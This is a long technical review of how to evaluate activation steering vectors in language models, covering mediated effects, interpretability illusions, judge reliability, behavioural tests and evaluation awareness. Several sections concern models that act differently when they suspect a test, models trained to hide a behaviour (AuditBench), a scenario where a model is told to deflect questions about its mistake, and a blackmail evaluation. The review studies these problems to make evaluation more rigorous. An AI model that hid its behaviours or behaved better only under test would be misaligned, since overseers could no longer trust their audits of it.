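In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors one layer at a time, using reinforcement learning to improve a model's maths. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. No later layer could process the vector, so its effect on each prediction was entirely direct. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B the word was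 "Step", and with greedy decoding, adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector.

So a purely direct effect can still change a model's reasoning, because the split covers only one prediction at a time. Once the model has written "To", it computes the rest of the answer from text that includes that word. Similarly, a sycophancy vector that only made "Yes" more likely as the first word could change the whole reply.

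A vector trained one layer earlier improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. When Sinii and colleagues moved this earlier vector to the end of the final layer in the Qwen model, accuracy fell to about what the last-layer vector achieved. When they inserted it after the final layer's attention but before its feed-forward step, it kept over half of its accuracy gain. Much of the vector's effect therefore came through the feed-forward step.

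They also tracked vectors from earlier layers as they passed through the Qwen model. The changes these vectors caused soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. By the end of the network, the changes from all the earlier layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector's effect. Steering before the last layer therefore seems to work differently from steering after it, at least for vectors trained on maths.

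### Reading words from steered activations

Panickssery looked for the sycophancy vector's effects in the layers after the edit using the logit lens, which takes a middle layer's activation and converts it into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. On a prompt about which value AI systems should focus on most, adding the vector made words about fairness and ethics more likely, while subtracting it favoured words about accuracy and honesty.

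She inferred that the model has "a high-level node" that sets the priority between pleasing the user and describing reality. She reasoned that if sycophancy came from many weakly related heuristics, an edit at one layer wouldn't change it so easily. Since steering worked at several layers, she thought the model computed this "decision node" over several layers.

The decoded words are weak evidence for this, because they would appear even if no later layer responded. The vector pointed towards "agree" and was still in the residual stream when she decoded the activations. A better test would subtract c·v before decoding, or decode the frozen run for comparison. Any words that appear only when the later layers can respond must come from those layers.

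Steering might also be easy because the vector triggers many separate heuristics at once. Suppose ten heuristics each add 0.2 to the score for a sycophantic answer. Triggering all of them adds 2.0, the same as triggering a single node worth 2.0. A mean difference could easily trigger them all, since it contains everything that consistently differs between the two sides of the pairs. Blocking the single node would remove the whole effect, whereas blocking one heuristic would remove a tenth of it. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement and praise have nearly perpendicular directions, which makes a single node less likely.

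The residual stream carries information forward, so editing something the model computed early can work at many later layers. Success at several layers therefore doesn't show that the model computes the decision gradually.

### Removing the direction

Adding a vector shows that a direction can influence the answer. To test whether the model normally relies on it, an evaluator can remove it:

h' = h − (h·u)·u

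where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. This differs from subtracting the steering vector. If an activation has a sycophancy component of 4, removal brings it to 0, while subtracting 2 brings it to 2. If the component is already 0, removal does nothing, but subtraction pushes it to −2, which may be a value the model never produces by itself. (Average activations are often far from zero, so it can be safer to replace the component with its average.)

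If the behaviour survives removal, the model may not have been using the direction, or another component may have taken over.

An informal experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a direction's apparent meaning can be misleading. When a model answered that grass is green, two features found by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder were active. Both were active on text about green and promoted green-related output words. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change it. When the question was about green's hex code, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Inhibiting meant steering the feature negatively, which may have done more than remove it.

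The features connected to different later features. Anthropic tested whether these connections could help Claude Opus 4.7 pick the feature that would change an answer, using ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Opus scored 0.457 from example texts alone, where 0 means always ranking the right feature first. It scored 0.446 when it also saw the output words each feature promoted, and 0.381 when it saw the later connections instead of those words. The sample is small and 0.381 is still far from perfect, but the result suggests that the components that respond to a vector are a better guide to its effects than the words it promotes.

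### Blocking parts of the later layers

If a vector has a mediated effect, the evaluator still needs to find out which parts of the later layers produce it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that a vector added to the residual stream changes all the inputs to attention and the feed-forward step at once, so researchers have to block them separately.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of refusal steering through three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections between components, estimated how much each connection contributed to steering, and held the less important ones at their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, measured on tokens where steering changed the model's prediction. The remaining connections recovered almost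 nothing.

In two of the models, they also compared mean-difference vectors with two kinds of trained vector. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their important connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Each vector also worked well when restricted to another's important connections, while random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This shows how vectors that look very different can change the same behaviour: they act through mostly the same connections.

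Freezing the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens reduced the refusal vector's steering success by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the tokens' values reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector from the inputs to the feed-forward steps reduced it by 45%. The vector therefore worked much more by changing what the model took from earlier tokens than by changing which tokens it attended to.

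Part of this mediated effect is simpler than it sounds. Suppose that adding the steering vector changes a token's value in some head by u. If the researcher adds the vector at every token, the head's output becomes

sum of aⱼ·(valueⱼ + u) = sum of aⱼ·valueⱼ + u

because the attention weights aⱼ add up to 1. Apart from rescaling, the head adds the same u whatever the text is about and wherever it attends. In effect, it turns the steering vector into a second steering vector. Removing just this contribution from every head lowered steering's success by 47%, so it accounts for most of the 64%.

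These second vectors were sometimes easier to interpret than the original. One trained vector for Gemma decoded to junk such as "httphttps", but the heads turned it into vectors that decoded to "forbidding", "never" and "malignant". A mediated effect can therefore come partly from later layers converting a fixed added vector into vectors for particular words, without any change in how the model evaluates the request.

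Sinii and colleagues found a similar route in their maths experiments. In Qwen, they recovered the full gain from the penultimate-layer vector by adding it only to the values of one attention head in the last layer and to the residual stream after attention. In Llama, no single head was enough to recover the full gain. This evidence covers two behaviours in fairly small models, and Cheng and colleagues traced only cases where steering had succeeded, so other vectors may depend more on attention weights.

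### Edits that use an unusual pathway

An edit can also produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion. They studied patching, which replaces the part of an activation that lies along some direction with the corresponding part from another input.

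In their toy network, an input x produces three internal numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second contributes nothing because it is 0 for every input. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the input of 5 into the input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0) raises the sum of the first two numbers from 1 to 5. The patch splits the difference of 4 equally between them, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5.

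After the edit, the network behaves as if its input were 5, but the edit works by making the second number nonzero, and that number is always zero in normal use. The changed behaviour therefore doesn't show that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0).

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, two people go to a shop, one gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. They trained a direction inside one feed-forward step to represent the order of the names. Patching along this direction between sentences with opposite orders reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching everything in that step increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the step's output, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Under the same check, the effect of a direction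 in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, which is somewhat reassuring for steering.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion", arguing that these results are facts about how networks represent information and that the check can reject good explanations. They applied the check to the third number in the toy network, which carries the input. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the true explanation fails the check.

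This depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length brings the output back to 5. But the direction (1, 1, 0) then passes the check too, because its remaining part points the same way. The check can't tell the two directions apart because the toy network has only one output. It has a better chance of working on the feed-forward step in GPT-2, which has 768 outputs.

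Their other objection was that the direction in GPT-2 changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, although the model gets 91.6% of such sentences right. They saw this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so one that removes about half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, so the disagreement may have narrowed since.

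*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. It proves that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. A large effect therefore doesn't show that a direction represents the concept more cleanly.

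In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the sentiment of a film review moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Directions are usually trained to have the largest possible effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained them to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Mean differences aren't trained on their effects, so they are less likely than optimised steering vectors to act through the pathways that produce this excess. The excess came mostly through attention weights, which had mattered little for refusal.

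### Comparing steered activations with natural ones

An activation that no real prompt would produce may be a warning sign of an unusual pathway. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation almost surely doesn't exactly match any that a prompt can produce. Only a finite number of prompts fit in a model's context window, while activations can vary continuously, so a shifted activation has practically no chance of matching one produced by a prompt. The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three models, by trying to reconstruct a prompt from the steered activations and by putting many examples before the question. Neither method found a match.

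However, the theorem applies to almost any vector, including one too weak to change any of the model's answers, so it doesn't show that the model processes steered activations in an unusual way. It is more useful as a warning about safety tests, because getting a model to stop refusing by steering it doesn't prove that a prompt could do the same.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of departure from natural activations, those that are harmless and those that switch on hidden pathways. To test whether the two can be told apart, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to edits, including added mean differences. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off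 to see which edits depended on them.

Two common measures of distance from natural activations were poor at identifying successful edits that used a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The edits that used the planted pathway were often closer to natural activations.

Looking at individual neurons in later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each neuron within the range of values it takes when the model naturally gives the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, so a neuron-level readout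 can look normal while the model is using the wrong mechanism.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The share was about 30% for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only with directions trained to avoid the part of the activation that normally carries the information. These results are encouraging for ordinary steering vectors, although the test could have missed unusual combinations of neuron values that were each within their usual range.

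### Models that recover from steering

Later computation can also work against a steering vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question while the vector was still active. The new answer contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

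The steering strength was set so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. The 70-billion-parameter Llama restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, improved in less than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 answers without steering. Vectors built from contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6% in the large model, so the result doesn't depend on using sparse autoencoder features.

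The model may have been responding to its own off-topic text rather than detecting the vector inside itself. To check, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of a steered answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. The text alone was therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering made corrections rarer and less successful.

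It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Across 447 recoveries, steered continuations scored 8.7 with no helpful text before them and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. On-topic context explains about half of the improvement, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction's wording or some internal mechanism could explain the rest. Selection may also contribute, because they count a restart as a recovery only if it improves the answer, which filters the model's own text but not the matched continuations.

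Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to recovery. Holding 26 features associated with on-topic or off-topic answers at zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% when random features were held at zero. On new questions, zeroing the 26 features reduced recoveries by 30% to 45%. Recovery is too rare to explain most failures of steering, but an evaluator who scores only the first few words of an answer would miss it.

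### Explanations in ordinary language

Decoding an activation into single words gives little idea of what the model is representing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in whole sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other uses that text to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

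The researchers checked the explanations partly by steering. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model. At high enough strength, the added vector changed the rhyme about half of the time. This may only be a direct effect of the vector making "mouse" more likely.

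Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus almost always gave an even number when the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. Since the edit was made at an earlier token and didn't specify an answer, it must have worked through later computation. This is a good example of a steering vector changing the information a model uses in its computation, though in a very simple setting.

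The explanations also contain many false details. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Accurate reconstruction does not ensure that the explanations are true. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B whose training started from deliberately implausible explanations. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as autoencoders that started from plausible ones, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

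Steered activations pose a further problem because the autoencoders are trained on unsteered ones. If an explanation of a steered activation mentions pleasing the user, it may only be describing the added vector. To check this, the evaluator should also get an explanation of the activation at the same layer with the intervening layers frozen, and compare the two explanations.

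## Testing whether decisions change or only the wording

A steering vector can change what many later layers compute without changing the model's decisions. Someone who steers a model towards caution presumably wants it to take fewer risks. If the model only picks the cautious option in a quiz, or describes itself as careful, the vector hasn't given it a new disposition, which is a tendency that shows up wherever it is relevant.

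Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of a new disposition because the question names the behaviour, lists it as one of two answers and asks for a single letter, often in the same format as the contrast pairs. The score can also change while the model's choices stay the same. If steering raises the probability of the risky answer from 0.20 to 0.45 on every question, the average more than doubles, but a model that always gives its most likely answer will answer every question as before.

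A change of tone doesn't show that a decision changed either, because a reply can sound humbler and still recommend the same thing. Similarly, a faithfulness vector made Gemma-3 12B mention misleading cues far more often but barely changed how often its answers matched those cues.

### Taking away the answer options

Tan and colleagues (2024) accepted that free text is what ultimately matters, but they used multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively and earlier work had found that the two generally agree. A few months later, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) questioned whether they do in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They added the published CAA corrigibility vector to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when two options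 were listed, but wrote that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization" when they were removed.

One exchange proves little, but they also ran a broader test. They took open-ended prompts, had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite, and measured how steering changed the model's probability of each. The corrigibility vector had erratic effects. The vector for preferring immediate rewards made both kinds of continuation less likely. Because the unwanted kind lost more, a score based only on the difference would have counted this as a success. (Llama 2 might never write anything like GPT-4's continuations, a limitation that Pres and colleagues acknowledge.)

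Generated text can also hide a steering vector's effect. In one example, a steered model continued "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the" with "latter", meaning the delayed reward, so the vector seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so the model could easily have written "immediate" in another sample. Pres and colleagues therefore asked evaluators to look at the model's probabilities as well as its text. They also called for realistic open-ended contexts, scores that can be compared across behaviours, and a baseline.

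In later results, the effect of steering depends on the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that sycophancy in free text averaged 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, so steering seems to have disrupted the model more than it controlled the behaviour.

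When Gao and colleagues retested the published CAA vectors, the refusal vector raised multiple-choice scores a lot but didn't increase refusal in free text. The hallucination vector worked in both formats. In both studies, steering changed sycophancy in free text but didn't increase refusal. Their results for hallucination conflict.

Im and Li reached a more favourable conclusion. The mean difference gave the best results on most of their datasets in free text, as it had in multiple choice. However, they built new vectors from full answers for the free-text test. Their result therefore suggests that the ranking of the methods carries over to free text, but it doesn't show that a vector built from answer letters also works there.

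Free-text answers also reveal damage that can't show up in a single-letter answer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, 12 of 288 matched sets of answers included one that didn't finish even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) found that steering controlled properties of summaries such as sentiment and topic, but that high strengths consistently led to repetition and invented facts. Prompting alone didn't degrade the summaries but gave weaker control, and combining a prompt with moderate steering worked best.

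### How far to trust the judge

In May 2026, *Don't Lose Focus* described free text scored by a language model as the standard setting for steering, so much of the evidence on steering now depends on whether those scores are right.

The best evidence for language-model judges comes from Gao and colleagues, who had three models score 918 answers and took the median score for each. Two people then rated 180 of the answers without knowing which were steered, and a third settled their disagreements. The human and automatic scores correlated at 0.927. The sample covered every combination of model, behaviour and steering strength, so the agreement wasn't limited to easy cases. But the study tested only three behaviours and one rubric. The judge that Luo and colleagues used for their sycophancy vectors agreed poorly with human raters, so a good result in one study doesn't show that the judge in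 another is reliable.

Some researchers check a judge with other measures instead. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate honesty and compassion from 0 to 100, then choose between pairs of answers. The comparisons can reveal inconsistent scoring, but not a bias that affects both tasks. They also measured how similar the steered answers were to those of a well-behaved unsteered model, and how much probability that model assigned to the steered answers. These measures identified the same layers as the judge did. They are weak checks on honesty, though, because "I found a flaw in the code" and "I found no flaw in the code" are very similar sentences.

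*Don't Lose Focus* avoided the judge by adding a TruthfulQA test in which the model chose between two letters. This removes any judge bias but brings back the problems of multiple choice. It seems better to have people rate a sample of answers for each behaviour without knowing which are steered.

### Tests that a change of wording should fail

Several behavioural tests are harder to pass by accident, although each one still leaves another explanation open:

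| Test | What it rules out | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, scored by raters who don't know which replies are steered | The vector only favours an answer letter | The vector adds a phrase or tone that raters like |
| A task where the behaviour costs the model something | The model only expresses the attitude when doing so is free | Steering makes the model worse at the task |
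| Implications that the contrast pairs never mention | The vector only fits the topics and wording of the pairs | A broad side effect, such as caution about everything |
| Several turns of challenge | The effect is limited to the first reply | The model is staying consistent with what it has already written |
| Another language | The vector only makes certain English words likelier | A shallow feature that doesn't depend on language, such as agreement |

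For the language test, the contrast pairs should stay in the original language. If the researcher translates them too, the test only shows that the method can produce a separate working vector for each language. In a conversation with several turns, the researcher can remove the vector after the first reply. If the behaviour continues at full strength, the conversation itself is sustaining it.

Herbster and colleagues argue that open-ended conversations reflect real use better than constrained formats, and ran several such tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In their main test, the system prompt told the model that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions. The affected user then asked about the mistake. The judge had a record of what the model ought to disclose, so omissions counted as dishonest. Steering raised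 the honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100.

Steering with a fixed vector restored honesty and compassion about as well as two methods that only adjust tokens on the wrong side of a threshold. The longer conversations revealed a difference that a test with one reply per question would have missed. With the fixed vector, the model repeated itself the most over several turns, and its replies gradually became less coherent in ten-turn conversations with a distressed user.

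Herbster and colleagues also tested the vector in the social deduction game Among Us, where impostors win by lying to the other players, called crewmates. When they steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one selective method and to 80% with the other. This is much better evidence than a questionnaire about honesty, but impostors would also lose more often if steering made them worse at the game in general. Steering the crewmates with the same vector would help separate these explanations, since honest crewmates shouldn't lose more often unless the vector harms their play.

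Their results on AuditBench are harder to explain in that way. Each AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour that it has been trained not to admit, and an investigating model has to identify it. With their honesty steering, the investigator succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool. Steering that only confused the models, or made them confess to anything, would give the investigator little help.

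### The same vector on questionnaires and gambling tasks

The most direct test of whether steering changes decisions or only wording is the October 2026 study of risk-taking by Kocielnik and colleagues. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families, on two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. In one gambling task the model turns over cards, and in the other it pumps up a balloon. Each extra card or pump risks a loss. One questionnaire asks about willingness to take risks. The other is a general personality test, which the researchers scored by how closely the answers match the profile of a risk-taker.

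They added the same vector at the same layers and strength in all four settings. Each questionnaire and task ran in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust its choices to fit an earlier answer.

The nine methods of making a vector fall into four groups. Two methods used instructions to take or avoid risks in the task. Two contrasted situations in which the model itself took more risk with situations in which it took less, without using written descriptions. Three used descriptions of a risk-taking person, and two used broad personality profiles that don't mention risk.

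For each vector, the researchers calculated

swing = score with the vector added − score with it subtracted

and divided this by the standard deviation of the swings from random vectors. They counted an effect as clear if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random vectors' average, in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Clear effects on choices | Median swing in choices | Median swing in self-report |
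|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 on the risk questionnaire, 6.9 on the personality test |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Random vectors are easy to beat, so the failures in the last two rows are more informative than the successes elsewhere. Stronger steering didn't help the vectors that failed. Their average effect on choices stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 units at strengths from half to eight times the usual one.

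Only the vectors from task instructions changed both the model's choices and its self-reports, and much of their effect on choices seems to come from a shortcut. One instruction was "Flip as many cards as possible", so the vector might just favour large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for shortcuts like this, covering quantities, the task's wording, the answer format and agreement with questionnaire items. They then removed each vector's components along those directions before adding it. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, and the remaining effect did not clearly exceed that of the random vectors at any strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs. The three families of vectors that had worked on the questionnaires kept 64% to 66% of their effect there.

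The test may be a little too strict. Wanting more cards is part of taking risks in a card game, so removing the quantity direction could also remove some of the intended behaviour. But if the list of twelve shortcuts is missing any, the remaining effects would look more genuine than they are.

The vectors that moved choices were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-report. Removing everything that the first group shared with the second left 92% to 97% of the effect on choices. This makes it possible to control the two separately. Kocielnik and colleagues blended one vector of each kind:

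blend = (1 − β)·choice vector ± β·self-report vector

With positive steering, the model's choices and self-reports moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With negative steering, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall (69% to 89% depending on the model). In those cases, the model described itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

This shows that an auditor can't rely on a model's description of itself, at least if someone may have tampered with its activations. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. If the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an equal blend points along (1, 1), and reversing the second vector makes the blend point along (1, −1). A blend can therefore move both outputs together even if the model has no disposition that links them. These percentages also count only the direction of each change, not its size.

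The results support the complaint that steering changes what a model says but not what it decides when the vector comes from descriptions of a personality. Vectors from the model's own choices did change its decisions, but they mostly failed on the other gambling task, so they don't seem to represent a general appetite for risk, which these models may not have. Human risk-taking also varies a lot between areas of life, and a general factor explains only part of it.

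The choices in this study are also close to multiple choice. The researchers read them from the probabilities of answer tokens in single decisions and didn't test agents that act over many steps. Prompting the models produced a similar ordering of the methods, so the gap between self-report and choices isn't specific to steering.

### Borrowing the tests for implanted beliefs

Research on false beliefs offers a more complete set of tests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model really believes an implanted false fact, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They implanted facts by writing a persuasive system prompt, by editing the weights associated with a fact, and by fine-tuning on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treat the fact as true. They didn't test steering vectors.

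In the first set of tests, which measured generality, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks is a direct question about the temperature, but all of them depend on it. The model mostly passed when it had been changed with prompts or synthetic documents, but failed when its weights had been edited directly.

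The researchers then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Beliefs from prompts often collapsed, but those from synthetic documents usually survived unless the fact was absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Giving a fine-tuned reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference.

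Finally, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. It usually classified the implanted facts as true, whether they came from prompts or documents, so this probe alone would have overstated how well the prompts worked. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected all but the most plausible facts from the documents. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a fact unusually and still believe it, since the synthetic documents also differ from normal text in style.

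The first two kinds of test would suit steering well. To test a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, an evaluator could ask for a sales forecast for a business the user is proud of, without asking for an opinion of the business. The user could then push back for several turns.

The probe needs a change before it can be used on steered activations. If w is the list of weights in a probe, its score after steering is

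w·(h + c·v) = w·h + c·(w·v)

By Belrose's theorem, the dot product w·v of the probe's weights and the mean difference is positive for any probe that has some success at predicting the contrast pairs' labels. Adding v therefore raises the probe's score for the behaviour even if no later layer responds. As with the logit lens, the evaluator should subtract c·v before applying the probe or compare the score with one from a frozen run.

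### When a model stops mentioning the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model might behave better in a safety test than with real users. Researchers usually detect it from the model's output. Steering against it may therefore remove mentions of testing from the output while the model still represents the situation as a test and behaves accordingly.

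Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested without saying so, using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this criterion, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations.

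These percentages are more useful for comparing settings than for estimating how often Claude suspects a test. With 50 descriptions per response, if one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than Claude expressed openly, because few of the 50 tokens came from the passage about being tested. Claude may also recognise a well-known benchmark without suspecting a trap.

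The researchers then took Claude's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested, subtracted its activations on a matched prompt, and steered Claude with the resulting vector. In all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector increased unspoken awareness and subtracting it reduced awareness. They also reanalysed an earlier audit of nine safety evaluations. Six had shown almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, stronger steering away from awareness steadily reduced both spoken and unspoken awareness.

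This suggests that steering did more than stop the model from saying that it was being tested. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one that the autoencoder read, so some of the change may come from the autoencoder describing the vector itself. They avoided this problem in another experiment, where they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Unspoken awareness was equal or lower in every case, although some of the differences were within noise. This supports the measure of unspoken awareness, but not the claim that steering changes what Claude believes. Lower awareness also doesn't establish that the model acts as it would with real users, which would have to be tested by comparing its actions separately.

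*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a measure closer to behaviour, which is how often a model produces a particular marker. The model produces it more often when the prompt suggests an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering vectors had less effect. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

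In open models, the internal signal of evaluation awareness hardly matches the awareness expressed in answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction for each of six models from prompts that said either "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, the direction separated test prompts from real conversations reasonably well in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions expressed no awareness of being tested, and the correlation between the internal signal and the score for expressed awareness was never above 0.19.

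That figure slightly overstates the mismatch. If a share p of the answers scores above zero and the rest are tied, even a perfect match gives a rank correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). For the model with the highest correlation, p was about 5%, so the maximum was about 0.39. Still, random directions reached 0.13 in that model, and in four of the six models they did at least as well as the real direction.

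Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models. Steering towards evaluation raised the spoken score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering away from it didn't reliably lower the score, because the score was already close to 0. So a direction can make a model talk about evaluation even if it hardly predicts when the model will do so on its own. Because the vector came from the phrase "AI evaluator", steering may work partly by injecting a concept that the model then mentions.

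### Whether models notice the vector

A steered model might also change its behaviour because it detects that something is wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, their colleague Jack Lindsey found that models can sometimes report the content of injected steering vectors.

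A model might detect a caution vector, conclude that it is being tested, and act cautiously for that reason. The vector would then pass a behavioural test without making the model more cautious in ordinary use. The problem is worse for evaluation awareness, where a vector meant to lower the model's suspicion that it is being tested could raise it. Models can sometimes report that a vector is present, which is a reason to check for this effect but doesn't show that it happens in ordinary steering experiments.

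An evaluator can ask the model whether it detects anything unusual before it has written any steered text. After that point, the model could also detect a problem by reading its own output. An unsteered model corrected the off-topic Llama answers even more often than the steered model did. The evaluator can then add unrelated vectors that the model detects as often as the caution vector. If those change its decisions by as much, the "caution" label explains little of the caution vector's effect.
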